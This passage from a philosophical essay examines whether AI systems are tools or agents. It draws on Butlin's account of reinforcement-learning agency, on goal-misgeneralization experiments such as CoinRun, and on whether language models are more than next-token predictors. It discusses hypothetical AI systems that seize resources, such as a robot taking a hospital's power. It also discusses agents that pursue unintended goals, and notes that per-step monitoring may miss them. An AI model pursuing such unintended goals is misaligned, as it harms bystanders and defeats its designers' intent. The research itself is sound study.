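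"Necessary" is often too strong a word for this. A house needs a roof, but extra resources are usually only helpful, and a system could often do its job with less. The recommendation to shorten planning periods also makes the contrast between managing and eliminating less sharp than it sounds. If a system doesn't need extra resources to finish a ten-minute task, giving it only such tasks removes that reason for acquiring them.

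The paper also says that when a system acquires resources in this way, "This is not a malfunction." Whether that is right depends on how much we include in the system's purpose. Suppose the robot keeps its owner's capsule cold by taking power from a hospital. If its function is only to preserve the owner, it has worked properly. If its designer meant it to preserve the owner without harming anyone else, then on an intentional theory it has malfunctioned. Designers rarely state all such limits, but they usually have some in mind.

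A defender of the tool claim can accept most of this account, since on it a system's ends come from outside and talk of its goals describes how it functions. Taking the hospital's power is a means to an end that the owner chose, so it needn't show that the robot has goals of its own. The account still counts against the last step of the inference, that a tool will behave as one, if behaving as a tool means doing only what the user would accept. The point about means doesn't apply to the robot that abandons its owner, because its new mission is not a means to the old one.

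### Who answers for the robot

Johnson, Bryson and Popa all want people to answer for what their machines do. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't require calling the machines tools. A sheepdog's owner may have to pay for the sheep it kills, although the dog has goals of its own. Likewise, a system's being an agent doesn't excuse its makers, so their responsibility for it doesn't show that it is a tool.

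In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) take up the hardest case for holding designers responsible, a program that changes its own programming. They use Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction to distinguish the user's view of a program from the designer's, and imagine that a table controls what the program does. If the program can't modify the table, the designer can see a difference between the program and a human agent that the user may not, and the designer bears full responsibility. They then consider a program that can rewrite the whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. Even then, they argue, the designer "retains strong moral responsibility".

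The change from "full" to "strong" allows the program's classification to change while the designer still bears much of the responsibility. Johnson gives a reason to think the designer's share remains large. People who release a program whose behavior they can't foresee are responsible for taking that risk. On this view, not knowing what the program will do is no excuse, because the designer knew she couldn't predict it.

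Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, his argument is that the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Popa discusses Matthias's example of a toy robot that learns to run around an apartment and injures a child. The designers didn't choose that behavior, but they wanted the robot to entertain children and should have known that a toy must also be safe. Popa thinks that the designers and the bodies that certified the toy can share the responsibility. This is convincing for a toy because the danger is obvious. It would be less convincing if careful testing could not have revealed the danger. The case against the designers would then depend on whether they should have released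 such a system at all.

Philosophers disagree about whether the machine itself could also be responsible. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes self-driving cars and trading programs as agents that decide without continuous human input but lack the agency that moral responsibility requires. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, allows that machines may choose their actions but excuses them because their designers determined in advance the beliefs and desires behind those choices. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä make a similar argument, comparing designed agents to people who have been manipulated. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, rejects this argument, and Dennett's parallel gives that side some support. If getting our desires from natural selection doesn't excuse us, getting them from a designer may not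 excuse a robot. None of these arguments for excusing machines depends on the machines being tools.

Even when everyone agrees about what a thing is, there may be nobody left to blame for the harm it does. If the robot injures someone in 2300, its builders will be long dead and its owner will have been asleep for centuries. The problem is not limited to autonomous machines. Johnson's landmine is clearly a mere artifact, and the people who designed and laid it may all be dead by the time a child steps on it.

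## An image classifier, an Atari player and the CoinRun agent: what training selects

Dretske thought that a machine could acquire functions its engineers never assigned if it learned from its environment. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from Dretske's theory and concludes that reinforcement learning, but not supervised learning, can produce an agent. If he is right, engineers who use reinforcement learning can produce an agent without meaning to.

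### Dretske's conditions and AlexNet

Butlin is looking for the simplest kind of agency, so he doesn't ask whether a system plans its life or reflects on its motives. He starts from the idea that an agent's activity can go well or badly. There is no right way for a glacier to carve a valley, so a glacier isn't an agent. A heart can pump well or badly, but it isn't an agent either, so agency requires more than a function.

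On Dretske's account, what a system does is an action if

1. an internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its environment,
2. the system learns to respond in a certain way when it is in that state, and
3. it learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and because the pellets taste good, that state comes to cause pecking. If the state had occurred when gravel was in view instead, the bird would not have learned to peck. Dretske says the state now represents red pellets and the bird acts on something like a belief.

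Dennett asked why the link has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One answer is that otherwise a thermostat would be an agent, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself, but he accepts the learning requirement because his own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet.

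His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. During training, the network received a photograph and gave a probability for each category. The training algorithm compared these with the correct label and adjusted the weights. Over many photographs, some pattern of activity inside the network came to correlate with pandas, and because of that correlation it came to cause the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions. But it only has a function, as a heart does, and doesn't pursue anything. Dretske would not have welcomed this result, since he wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning.

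Butlin traces the difference to what happens after an output. If AlexNet calls a panda a bear, the algorithm supplies the right answer, and the next photograph is the same as it would have been anyway. In reinforcement learning, the system gets only a score, and what it does affects what it faces next. A system that learns in this way can learn to do one thing because it leads to another. He therefore holds that something is an agent if and only if

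- it has gone through a process, involving learning, that makes some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and
- this process is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, which is their value as means to something later.

His second condition has two parts. Information about which inputs follow which outputs must influence the process, and the process must have the function of promoting some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. If an engineer programs a robot to take the shortest way through a maze, the robot's actions are means to getting out, but on this view it isn't an agent because it didn't learn them.

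### How credit for a reward passes back

Butlin's main example of an agent is DQN, short for Deep Q-Network, a program that reached human-level scores on Atari video games in 2015. It received the screen's pixels and the game score, and chose among the moves a human player could make. Its engineers trained it separately on each game, and it lost its skill at one game when they trained it on another.

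Nobody told DQN which move was best. After each move, it received only the change in the score and the new screen. This is a problem because a move may earn nothing and still be necessary for a high score later. The program deals with it by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each move, it adjusts this estimate in the direction of an error:

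R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate of the best action's value in the new state. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. So R + γQ(s′, a′) is an estimate of what the action was worth, made one step later, and the formula subtracts the old estimate from it.

Imagine a game in which the player starts next to a cherry and a ladder. Eating the cherry earns 1 point and ends the game. Climbing the ladder earns nothing, but opening the trunk at the top earns 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction moves an estimate by half the error. The program sometimes tries moves at random, and it happens to climb the ladder on its first two attempts.

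| After attempt | Estimate for climbing the ladder | Estimate for opening the trunk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

On the first attempt, the error for climbing is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the estimate for climbing doesn't change. The error for opening the trunk is 10 − 0 = 10, and the estimate for opening it rises to 5. On the second attempt, climbing still earns no points, but it now leads to a state whose best action has an estimate of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for climbing rises to 2.25. This is more than the program can ever earn from the cherry, so it will now prefer the ladder. With more play, the estimates approach 10 for the trunk and 9 for the ladder.

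Training has passed credit for the 10 points back one step, to an action that earned no points itself. In a longer game, credit would pass back further in the same way. The program now climbs because of what climbing leads to, and AlexNet's answers can't be explained in that way.

Other methods meet the condition too. In Monte Carlo control, for example, a program plays a whole game, records how much reward followed each move, and favors the moves with the highest average. It never represents which state follows which, but the later states still affect what it learns. Butlin excludes programs that choose repeatedly among slot machines with different payouts, because pulling one lever doesn't change what the next pull offers. He also excludes programs that plan with a model their programmer supplied, since they learn nothing.

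Engineers often stop training when a system is good enough and then run it with fixed weights. Butlin counts such a system as an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. For the same reason, he thinks a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

### From functions to goals

Etiological theories are hard to apply to neural networks because weights have no ancestors, and theories that don't require ancestors tend to imply that gas leaks have functions. Nicholas Shea avoids both problems by listing the kinds of history that can give a feature a function, which include natural selection and learning from feedback. In both cases, the feature has persisted because of certain effects, and its function is to produce them. The break in the scientist's hose also persisted because of its effects, but not through natural selection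 or learning.

Shea includes learning on his list because learning and evolution both build complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes, which is what makes talk of functions useful in explaining those systems. Butlin adds that ways of learning have functions themselves, which come from evolution or from the people who design them. So the engineers' intentions still matter to some extent, because they made the training algorithm to improve the score. But that intention is as general as Thompson's intention that every cell should help to separate his tones, and it doesn't determine what any particular weight is for.

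On this account, the pattern in AlexNet that responds to pandas has a function because training preserved it for its effect on the network's answers. Parts of a system can have functions, but Butlin attributes goals only to whole systems, because the whole system deals with an environment over many steps. A system has a goal if we can explain some of its outputs by how they tend to increase reward over an episode. DQN meets this requirement and AlexNet doesn't.

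A goal in this sense is a standard that a system's history sets for it, much as the history of can openers sets a standard for can openers. Butlin says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. So his claim that DQN has a goal implies that some of its moves are better or worse by that standard, but not that it will keep making the better ones when the game changes.

### A copy that learned by example

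Engineers can record which button DQN presses on each screen of a game and, with enough of these recordings as labeled examples, use supervised learning to train a second network that presses the same buttons on the same screens. Butlin says that this copy is not an agent. The training algorithm only compared each of the copy's answers with the recorded one, so what happened next in the game had no effect on its training. The value of climbing the ladder influenced what the copy learned only by making climbing common in the recordings.

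This follows from his view that agency depends on history. He also accepts that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

But the copy has a history, unlike the swamp creature. It presses those buttons because DQN did, and DQN pressed them because they led to points. On Millikan's theory, a heart inherits its function from earlier hearts, although nothing tested its own pumping while it was growing. It seems that a copied habit should inherit a function in the same way. Butlin could accept this and reply that goals, unlike functions, can't be inherited, because a goal requires sensitivity to consequences in the system's own training.

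That reply is awkward when someone copies the weights themselves. His claims are about particular running systems, not algorithms, and a company may run thousands of systems from one set of weights. Only the system the company trained did any learning, but nobody would want to say it is the only agent. So he should say that the others count as agents because their outputs also result from a process that included reinforcement learning. But this is also true of the network that learned from the recordings. It differs from the others in that the engineers copied DQN's behavior instead of its weights, which seems a small difference to decide whether a system is an agent.

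One could avoid the problem by looking at what a system can do now. *Agency as a functional kind*, a 2026 article in Mind & Language, holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. DQN might fail that test, since it estimates how many points will follow an action without predicting what the next screen will show. Butlin rejects accounts based on what happens just before an action because he thinks they would have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, neither of which does much reasoning at that point.

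His claim about the copy is reasonable if we want to explain why each network has its habits, but it doesn't help us predict them. DQN and its copy do the same thing on any screen that the recordings cover, so someone worried about what a system will do has as much reason to worry about the copy as about DQN.

### Language models

In 2022 Butlin concluded that large language models such as GPT-3 are not agents in their basic form. During training, such a model's predictions don't affect the text it is learning from, so it can't learn to choose one word for the sake of a later one. When people use the model to write, its words do become part of its next input, but this happens only after training. *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that models that only predict have no apparent incentive to take steps that bring benefits beyond a single prediction.

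Butlin mentions that OpenAI later trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, by reinforcement learning on people's judgments of its replies. He doesn't say whether this made it an agent, and the answer depends on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, earlier words affect later inputs, and the final score affects how the model learns to choose the earlier ones. If the whole reply is the output, the episode ends after one output, which is more like pulling the lever of a slot machine. He treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation program, which is some reason to prefer the second description.

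Language model training has changed since then. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, say that the most advanced systems typically go through several stages. The models learn to predict text, then learn from examples of good replies, then from human feedback, and then by reinforcement with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer to a math problem is correct. Companies also use reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. A model might have to repair a program by reading an error message, opening a file, changing a line and running the tests, and it gets a reward only if every test passes.

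A model trained like this meets Butlin's condition. Like climbing the ladder, opening the file brings no reward itself, but it determines what the model reads next, and training favors it in attempts that end well. The usual algorithms roughly make the steps of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. They don't keep a table of Q values, but they resemble Monte Carlo control, which he accepts. The fixed weights that customers use don't disqualify the model, since he counts systems as agents after training has ended.

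Most of what such a model can do still comes from predicting text, and he thinks a system's degree of agency depends on how much of its output the right kind of learning explains. The model may be an agent when it repairs a program and hardly one when it continues a poem. He also hasn't settled the question. In the abstract of a forthcoming paper, listed in the philosophy directory PhilPeople, he discusses systems that combine a language model with other components so that they can act. He says it is not obvious that these systems are agents at all, because they choose what to do by querying a language model.

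*Goals Without Authors*, from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, goes further than Butlin's 2022 verdict in one respect, suggesting that models can pick up something like human goals just by learning to predict what humans write. It adds that reinforcement learning then moves a model away from faithful prediction and toward behaving as a coherent agent. In Butlin's terms, a model that has only learned to predict text is like the copy that learned from recordings, because the people who wrote the text were agents and the model learned to continue it as they did.

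This is a problem for the claim that a system is a tool because its builders meant to make one. A company can sincerely intend to build a tool and still train it with rewards for finishing long tasks. On his theory, that training can make the system an agent, whatever the company intended.

### The coin at the right end

Even if a system has a goal, we may not be able to tell from its training which goal it has. The standard example comes from an experiment on CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". The only reward was for collecting the coin.

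Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of CoinRun for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay next to the wall at the right end. The agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places that the agents could reach, the agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

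Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with a moved coin, and their agent got the coin 59.13 percent of the time. A simple program that always moved or jumped right got it 55.50 percent of the time, by bumping into it. They think the agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and pitfalls. In one level the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

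The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to run right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the agent's two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor, which chose the moves, had learned to go right. The critic, which estimated how much reward was coming, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin.

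They called this failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but seems to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. To distinguish this from incompetence, they tested whether a given path more probably came from a system pursuing some goal or from a simple fixed rule. In a small grid world, they constructed a path that went straight to where the goal had been in training, and their test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. For a path that wandered at random, the probability was 0.07. The test uses only behavior, so a copy that learned from recordings could pass it as easily as the original.

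The CoinRun experiment is old, and its agent was a small network that played one game, so it is no evidence of what current systems can do. It is still useful because everyone knew what the reward was, and the reward was exactly what the researchers wanted. The agent went wrong anyway. Layzell's receivers, by contrast, scored well because his formula rewarded something he didn't want.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same kind of failure elsewhere. One of their agents had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe the penalties. They also gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic in which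 it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" By their definition, a system can pursue the wrong goal without any inner representation of a goal, as long as its behavior amounts to doing some task well.

### When two goals earn the same reward

Selection left it unclear whether the frog's visual system is for detecting food or small, dark, moving things, since the two mostly went together. In CoinRun the match was perfect, because in every training level the coin and the right end were in the same place. The difference this makes to the reward is easy to calculate:

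average reward gap = share of levels that separate the two goals × loss on each such level

If the coin is always at the end, an agent that runs right and an agent that seeks the coin get exactly the same score, however many levels they play. If some levels have the coin elsewhere, the gap between their scores depends on how common those levels are and how much the agent that runs right loses on them. In Armstrong and colleagues' test, it missed the coin about 41 percent of the time. If a perfect coin seeker never misses, the loss averages about 4.1 of the 10 points.

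| Share of levels with the coin elsewhere | Average gap per level, out of 10 points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.004 |
| 2 percent | 0.08 |
| 10 percent | 0.41 |

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results, so a gap of less than one percent of the reward was enough to matter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments with a mouse in a maze, which sometimes needed a larger share of such levels. In one game the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another the mouse needed keys to open chests. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in both until about 10 percent of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent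 was enough.

They also proved a general result, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Real training stops short of the best possible score by an amount they call ε. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each level where the two goals call for different behavior, so its average loss is at most the share of such levels. If that share is no larger than ε, the agent may be as good as training requires. They proved only that training can produce such an agent, not that it will.

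*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a broader class of training methods. If training doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a very different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the different one in new situations. One of its examples is an agent that learns to predict whether computer code is correct. If the people who label the training data never make a mistake, predicting what is correct earns the same score as predicting what the labelers will say.

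Watching each step doesn't necessarily help. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, discusses methods that score each step of a system's reasoning instead of just the final answer. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that they can detect a system pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. CoinRun suggests why they might not, since every step to the right served either goal.

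In CoinRun, the reward came from touching the coin, so running right to the end of the level would have earned nothing if the researchers had removed the coin. Someone who agrees with Millikan about the frog can therefore reasonably say that the agent's behavior is for getting the coin. Someone who agrees with Neander can reply that the agent's moves hardly depended on the coin but did depend on which direction was right. Both answers are consistent with everything that happened in training.

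Butlin's account favors the first answer, or something close to it. On his view, the agent's moves are subject to the standard of increasing reward, and an agent that runs past the coin falls short of that standard. So he could say that it had the right goal and failed to achieve it. But then "goal" no longer means what the agent will try to reach, as it does for Langosco and colleagues.

In another of their experiments, they trained a mouse to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials. During training, the yellow thing and the line were one object, so, unlike with the coin, it makes no sense to ask which of the two the reward came from. So the training gives us no reason to say that the mouse's behavior was for finding lines rather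 than yellow things, or the other way around.

### Whether the designers' intention can break the tie

An intentional theorist would say that the CoinRun agent is for collecting coins because its designers wanted an agent that does this, and that it malfunctions when it runs past one. Nothing in the history of training contradicts this. So where selection doesn't favor either of two candidate functions, it seems reasonable to use the designers' intention to decide between them. This wouldn't make intention the source of every function in the network, because it would decide only what training leaves open.

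This works only if the designers intended one thing rather than the other. In the original game, everyone had in mind a coin at the end of the level, and nobody needed to ask whether the coin or the end mattered until somebody moved the coin. We can still settle that case because the designers attached the reward to the coin. The mouse is a harder case. Langosco and colleagues write that going to the gem is a failure "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems", but someone who just wanted the mouse to find the yellow line may have had no view about yellow gems, and then the tie remains.

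On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, users who want an agent that collects coins have to justify their belief that it can. Its training scores don't justify that belief, because an agent that ignores coins would have scored the same.

Even if the designers have a clear intention and it settles the function, the agent will still run right. The two goals earned the same reward in training but could lead to different behavior on a new level. What the agent did there depended on which goal was easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues call a network's tendencies to learn some goals more readily than others inductive biases, and they expect it to learn a substitute goal when that goal involves simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the intended one.

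Armstrong and colleagues showed how an intention can change an agent's behavior. Their method let an agent explore 50 levels with the coin moved, without any reward, and then produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, either reaching the right end or getting the coin. A person could then choose the right hypothesis by looking at a picture for each, which supplied a single bit of information. After another 100,000 steps of training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin 71.70 percent of the time, up from 59.13. When nobody chose and the agent pursued the average of both, the rate was 65.42 percent.

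The title's claim to have solved the problem is too strong, because the researchers tested the method on one game, the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the method belongs to the company where two of them work. But the experiment shows that an intention can determine what counts as failure without changing what a system does. From the beginning, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, so running past it was a failure. That intention didn't change how the agent behaved when the coin was moved until somebody saw levels where the two goals required different actions, expressed a preference between them, and trained the agent on it.

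Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a second program to find such levels automatically while the agent trains. It looks for levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. If the agent always runs to the corner, regret is high wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so the program shows it more of those levels. They prove that an agent which nearly minimizes the worst regret must also nearly maximize the true reward in any new mix of the same levels. In experiments, agents trained with their methods went to the cheese in the corner game even when only 1 percent of levels were separating, but one of the methods did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. They assume that designers can train on separating levels once they have found them and that the reward there is correct. The second assumption is a large one, because it requires the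 designers to have known what they wanted in situations they may never have thought about.

Designers who can't do this could still try to predict what the agent will pursue. Brown and Young trained 298 small agents to find objects of a given shape and color in mazes, some on one goal and some on two in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. The agents' choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90 percent of the others. Shape generally mattered more to them than color, whereas the mouse in Langosco and colleagues' gem experiment favored color, so an engineer can't rely on a general rule about which feature a network will follow.

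Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It worked well, even for agents trained in two stages, though the researchers had fitted it only to agents trained in one. A version that ignored everything before the last stage did worse, because agents kept some of their preference for features of their first goal even when the second goal didn't have them. The evidence comes from one type of network in simple mazes, and nobody knows whether the result applies to language models. If it does, engineers would have to know what the earlier stages of training left behind, as well as what they want from the last one.

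## Language models: from text prediction to assistants

Language models, like Brown and Young's maze agents, are trained in stages. Each stage has a different test of success, so what the model is for may change from one stage to the next. Suppose a company trains a model and eventually sells it as an assistant. We can look at how the model handles the question "What is the capital of Australia?" at each stage.

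### One model, three tests of success

Pre-training starts from random weights and a vast collection of text, which software splits into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that did come next more probable in that context. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so a probability of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.6 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7.

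Pre-training scores a model on how well it predicts text, whether or not the text is true. If a web page says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then "Sydney" is the correct prediction there. When someone asks the pre-trained model "What is the capital of Australia?", it may reply "Canberra", but it may also continue with "What is the capital of Austria?", because questions like this often appear in lists.

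The company then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The company collects prompts that could lead to bad answers, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb or a factual question with only one true answer.
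2. The model answers each prompt several times, and workers rank the answers by explicit norms, which typically include honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness.
3. Engineers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would rank any answer.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

A worker who knows Australia's capital will rank "Canberra" above "Sydney", and probably above a response that is another quiz question. The company then deploys the model with fixed weights. Some commercial chatbots combine the user's text with a hidden "pre-prompt", which may instruct the model to be truthful.

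| Stage | What the company changes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | All the weights, starting from random values | Giving a high probability to the next token of an existing text |
| Fine-tuning on rankings | The weights, starting from their pre-trained values | Giving an answer that the reward model expects people to prefer |
| Deployment | The hidden instructions, but not the weights | Giving the customer a useful answer |

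### Whether the model is "just" a next-token predictor

Some people look only at the first row of this table. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls it "an engineering fact" that predicting the next token is what a language model does. The view that a language model does nothing more resembles the view that an AI system is a tool because engineers built it as one. People who hold either view infer what a thing is from how it was made.

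Grzankowski and colleagues think the dispute has practical consequences. If language models only predict tokens, they write, it is hard to see how the models could threaten humanity's existence or why we should blame them for biased answers. The first claim is doubtful, because a model that runs in a loop with access to email can do damage by predicting tokens, whatever its function is. But they are right that we would hold the model to a different standard, since a predictor that correctly predicts bad advice has succeeded, even though an adviser who gave the same advice would have failed.

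They begin by asking why a hard-nosed description of a language model should stop at tokens, when the model only does arithmetic and could be called just a number cruncher. Their answer is that the model is more than a number cruncher because it was trained to predict tokens, and its weights have their values because of that objective. But later training has objectives too, such as giving answers that people find satisfactory. Anyone who relies on the first objective to call the model a token predictor can't ignore the later ones.

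"Next-token prediction" can mean two things. It can describe a mechanism, producing a probability for every possible next token, or a standard, matching the next token of an existing text. Fine-tuning on rankings keeps the mechanism but replaces the standard. When the fine-tuned model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, there needn't be any text whose next word it is predicting. So Shanahan's engineering fact is true of the assistant's mechanism, but we can't infer from it what counts as success for the assistant.

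Grzankowski and colleagues' second argument is about explanation. Suppose one system has learned to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so, they argue, token prediction alone can't explain why the first is good on baseball and bad on baking. The obvious reply is that the two systems learned to predict different texts, which explains the difference without assuming that either has a higher function.

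They also compare the reductive view with the "gene's eye view" of evolution, on which natural selection operates only on genes. The biologist and philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, which deal with the world and so determine which replicators get copied. Genes build organisms, but a biologist who looked only at genes would miss how organisms live and die. In the same way, they argue, the model assembles an answer token by token, but it can do so only because it has learned how tokens fit together in sentences and paragraphs. Someone who believes the model's function is to predict tokens can accept all of this, since a good predictor needs to learn how sentences work. The comparison shows that we need more than tokens to explain how a model does its job, but it doesn't show that the job has changed. The argument from later objectives is what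 supports the claim that it has.

The comparison with evolution does help with a problem that came up for Thompson's circuit and for trained networks. Justin Garson's theory gives functions only to things that outlast rivals, and it was not obvious that a network's weights have rivals. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a simple learner that chooses among responses at random, in proportion to a weight for each, and increases the weight of a response that succeeds. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" both start with a weight of 1 and each success adds 1, the chance of "Canberra" rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after it succeeds once and to 3/4 after it succeeds twice. The same numbers can describe the share of a population that has a certain trait. The responses are rivals because a rise in one share lowers the other. A language model doesn't store a separate weight for each response, so the match isn't exact.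 But its probabilities for the next token also have to add up to 1, so its habits of response still compete with one another, though its weights may not.

### Play-Doh, WD-40 and the rule about development

Grzankowski and colleagues hold that a thing's function is what its makers designed it to do, but that the design can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started to play with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy, added colors and made molds for it. On their view, it became a toy through changes in both use and development. If the company had kept refining it only for cleaning, it would have remained a wallpaper cleaner that children used as a toy.

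Their contrasting example is WD-40, whose makers developed it to displace water from machine parts (WD stands for "water displacement"). Many people use it as a lubricant and to remove rust, but Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company has altered the basic product to make it better at either. They conclude that it is "just a water displacer". The two examples imply that use changes a thing's function only if it guides the thing's further development.

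Beth Preston's theory leads to a different conclusion about WD-40. She holds that a thing gets a new proper function when people reproduce it because of a new effect. A company that sells WD-40 to people with squeaky hinges has a reason to keep making it that is unrelated to displacing water. On her theory, that is enough to make lubricating one of its functions, even if nobody changes the formula.

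One variation on the example favors Preston. Suppose the company's chemists hear that customers use the product on hinges, test twenty new formulas for this purpose, and keep the old one because it works best. If the rule requires a change in the product, WD-40 is still not for lubricating, but it would have been if the old formula had been slightly worse. That can't be right. Natural selection often preserves a trait by eliminating variants, and the trait keeps its function even though it has stopped changing. So the rule should count a decision to keep the product the same, if the new use was a reason for that decision. But then an unchanged formula isn't evidence that lubricating had no influence on it.

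Other things seem to change function without any further development. Nobody altered Dennett's coin machine when it went to Panama, yet detecting quarter-balboas became its function once the franchise holder chose it for that. Laws are another example. *The Death of the Legal Author* notes that even theorists who more or less equate an artifact's proper function with its designed one concede that use can change the proper function over time. Courts may apply an old statute for decades to a problem its drafters never heard of. It would be strange to say that the statute acquires this function only when the legislature amends it.

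Redevelopment for a new use is therefore good evidence that a thing has a new function, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for one. Grzankowski and colleagues' conclusion about assistants depends only on redevelopment being good evidence, because companies do redevelop pre-trained models to answer questions, write medical reports or adopt an agreeable tone. Whether redevelopment is necessary matters more for a model that nobody has fine-tuned. People used GPT-3 to translate and summarize before its makers had adapted it to follow instructions. If redevelopment is necessary, GPT-3 was then a next-token predictor that people used as a translator, just as they use WD-40 as a lubricant.

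### Functions gained by fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether anything a language model produces can be about the world without a person to interpret it. They approach this through functions, as Millikan does with the frog. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are what it is supposed to achieve by predicting tokens. Success at the proximate function depends only on words, but success at an ultimate function may depend on facts, such as which city is the capital of Australia.

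They argue that RLHF can give a model an ultimate function of this kind, because truthfulness is one of the norms workers use to rank answers. If the model outputs "Sydney" after fine-tuning, it has failed to perform one of its functions, whereas a model that has only been pre-trained may have predicted the text correctly with the same output. A model can have this function even if it is inaccurate. Prey animals often react to a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm harms them less than a missed predator, but the function of the reaction is still to respond to predators.

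Training connects the facts to the model's weights only indirectly. Workers can rank answers only by what they believe to be true, and the reward model only predicts their rankings. If a worker believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the training favors "Sydney". This is one way fine-tuning can select things its designers would reject. So an etiological theorist has to choose whether the model's function is to give true answers or to give answers that the workers consider true, much as she has to choose between food and small, dark, moving things for the frog. An intentional theorist can appeal to the designers' intention, as with the coin in CoinRun. The designers wrote "be truthful" in the instructions, not "say what you think the workers believe", so she can say that the model is for giving true answers.

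Coelho Mollo and Millière also look for ultimate functions in models without fine-tuning. One source is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. In an experiment they discuss, the prompt paired color words with the numbers that specify the colors on a screen, and the model had to supply the numbers for "cyan". The correct answer depends on the color. They count this as learning, although the weights don't change, because researchers have compared it to a temporary version of the weight adjustments made in training. A function acquired this way lasts only until the conversation ends.

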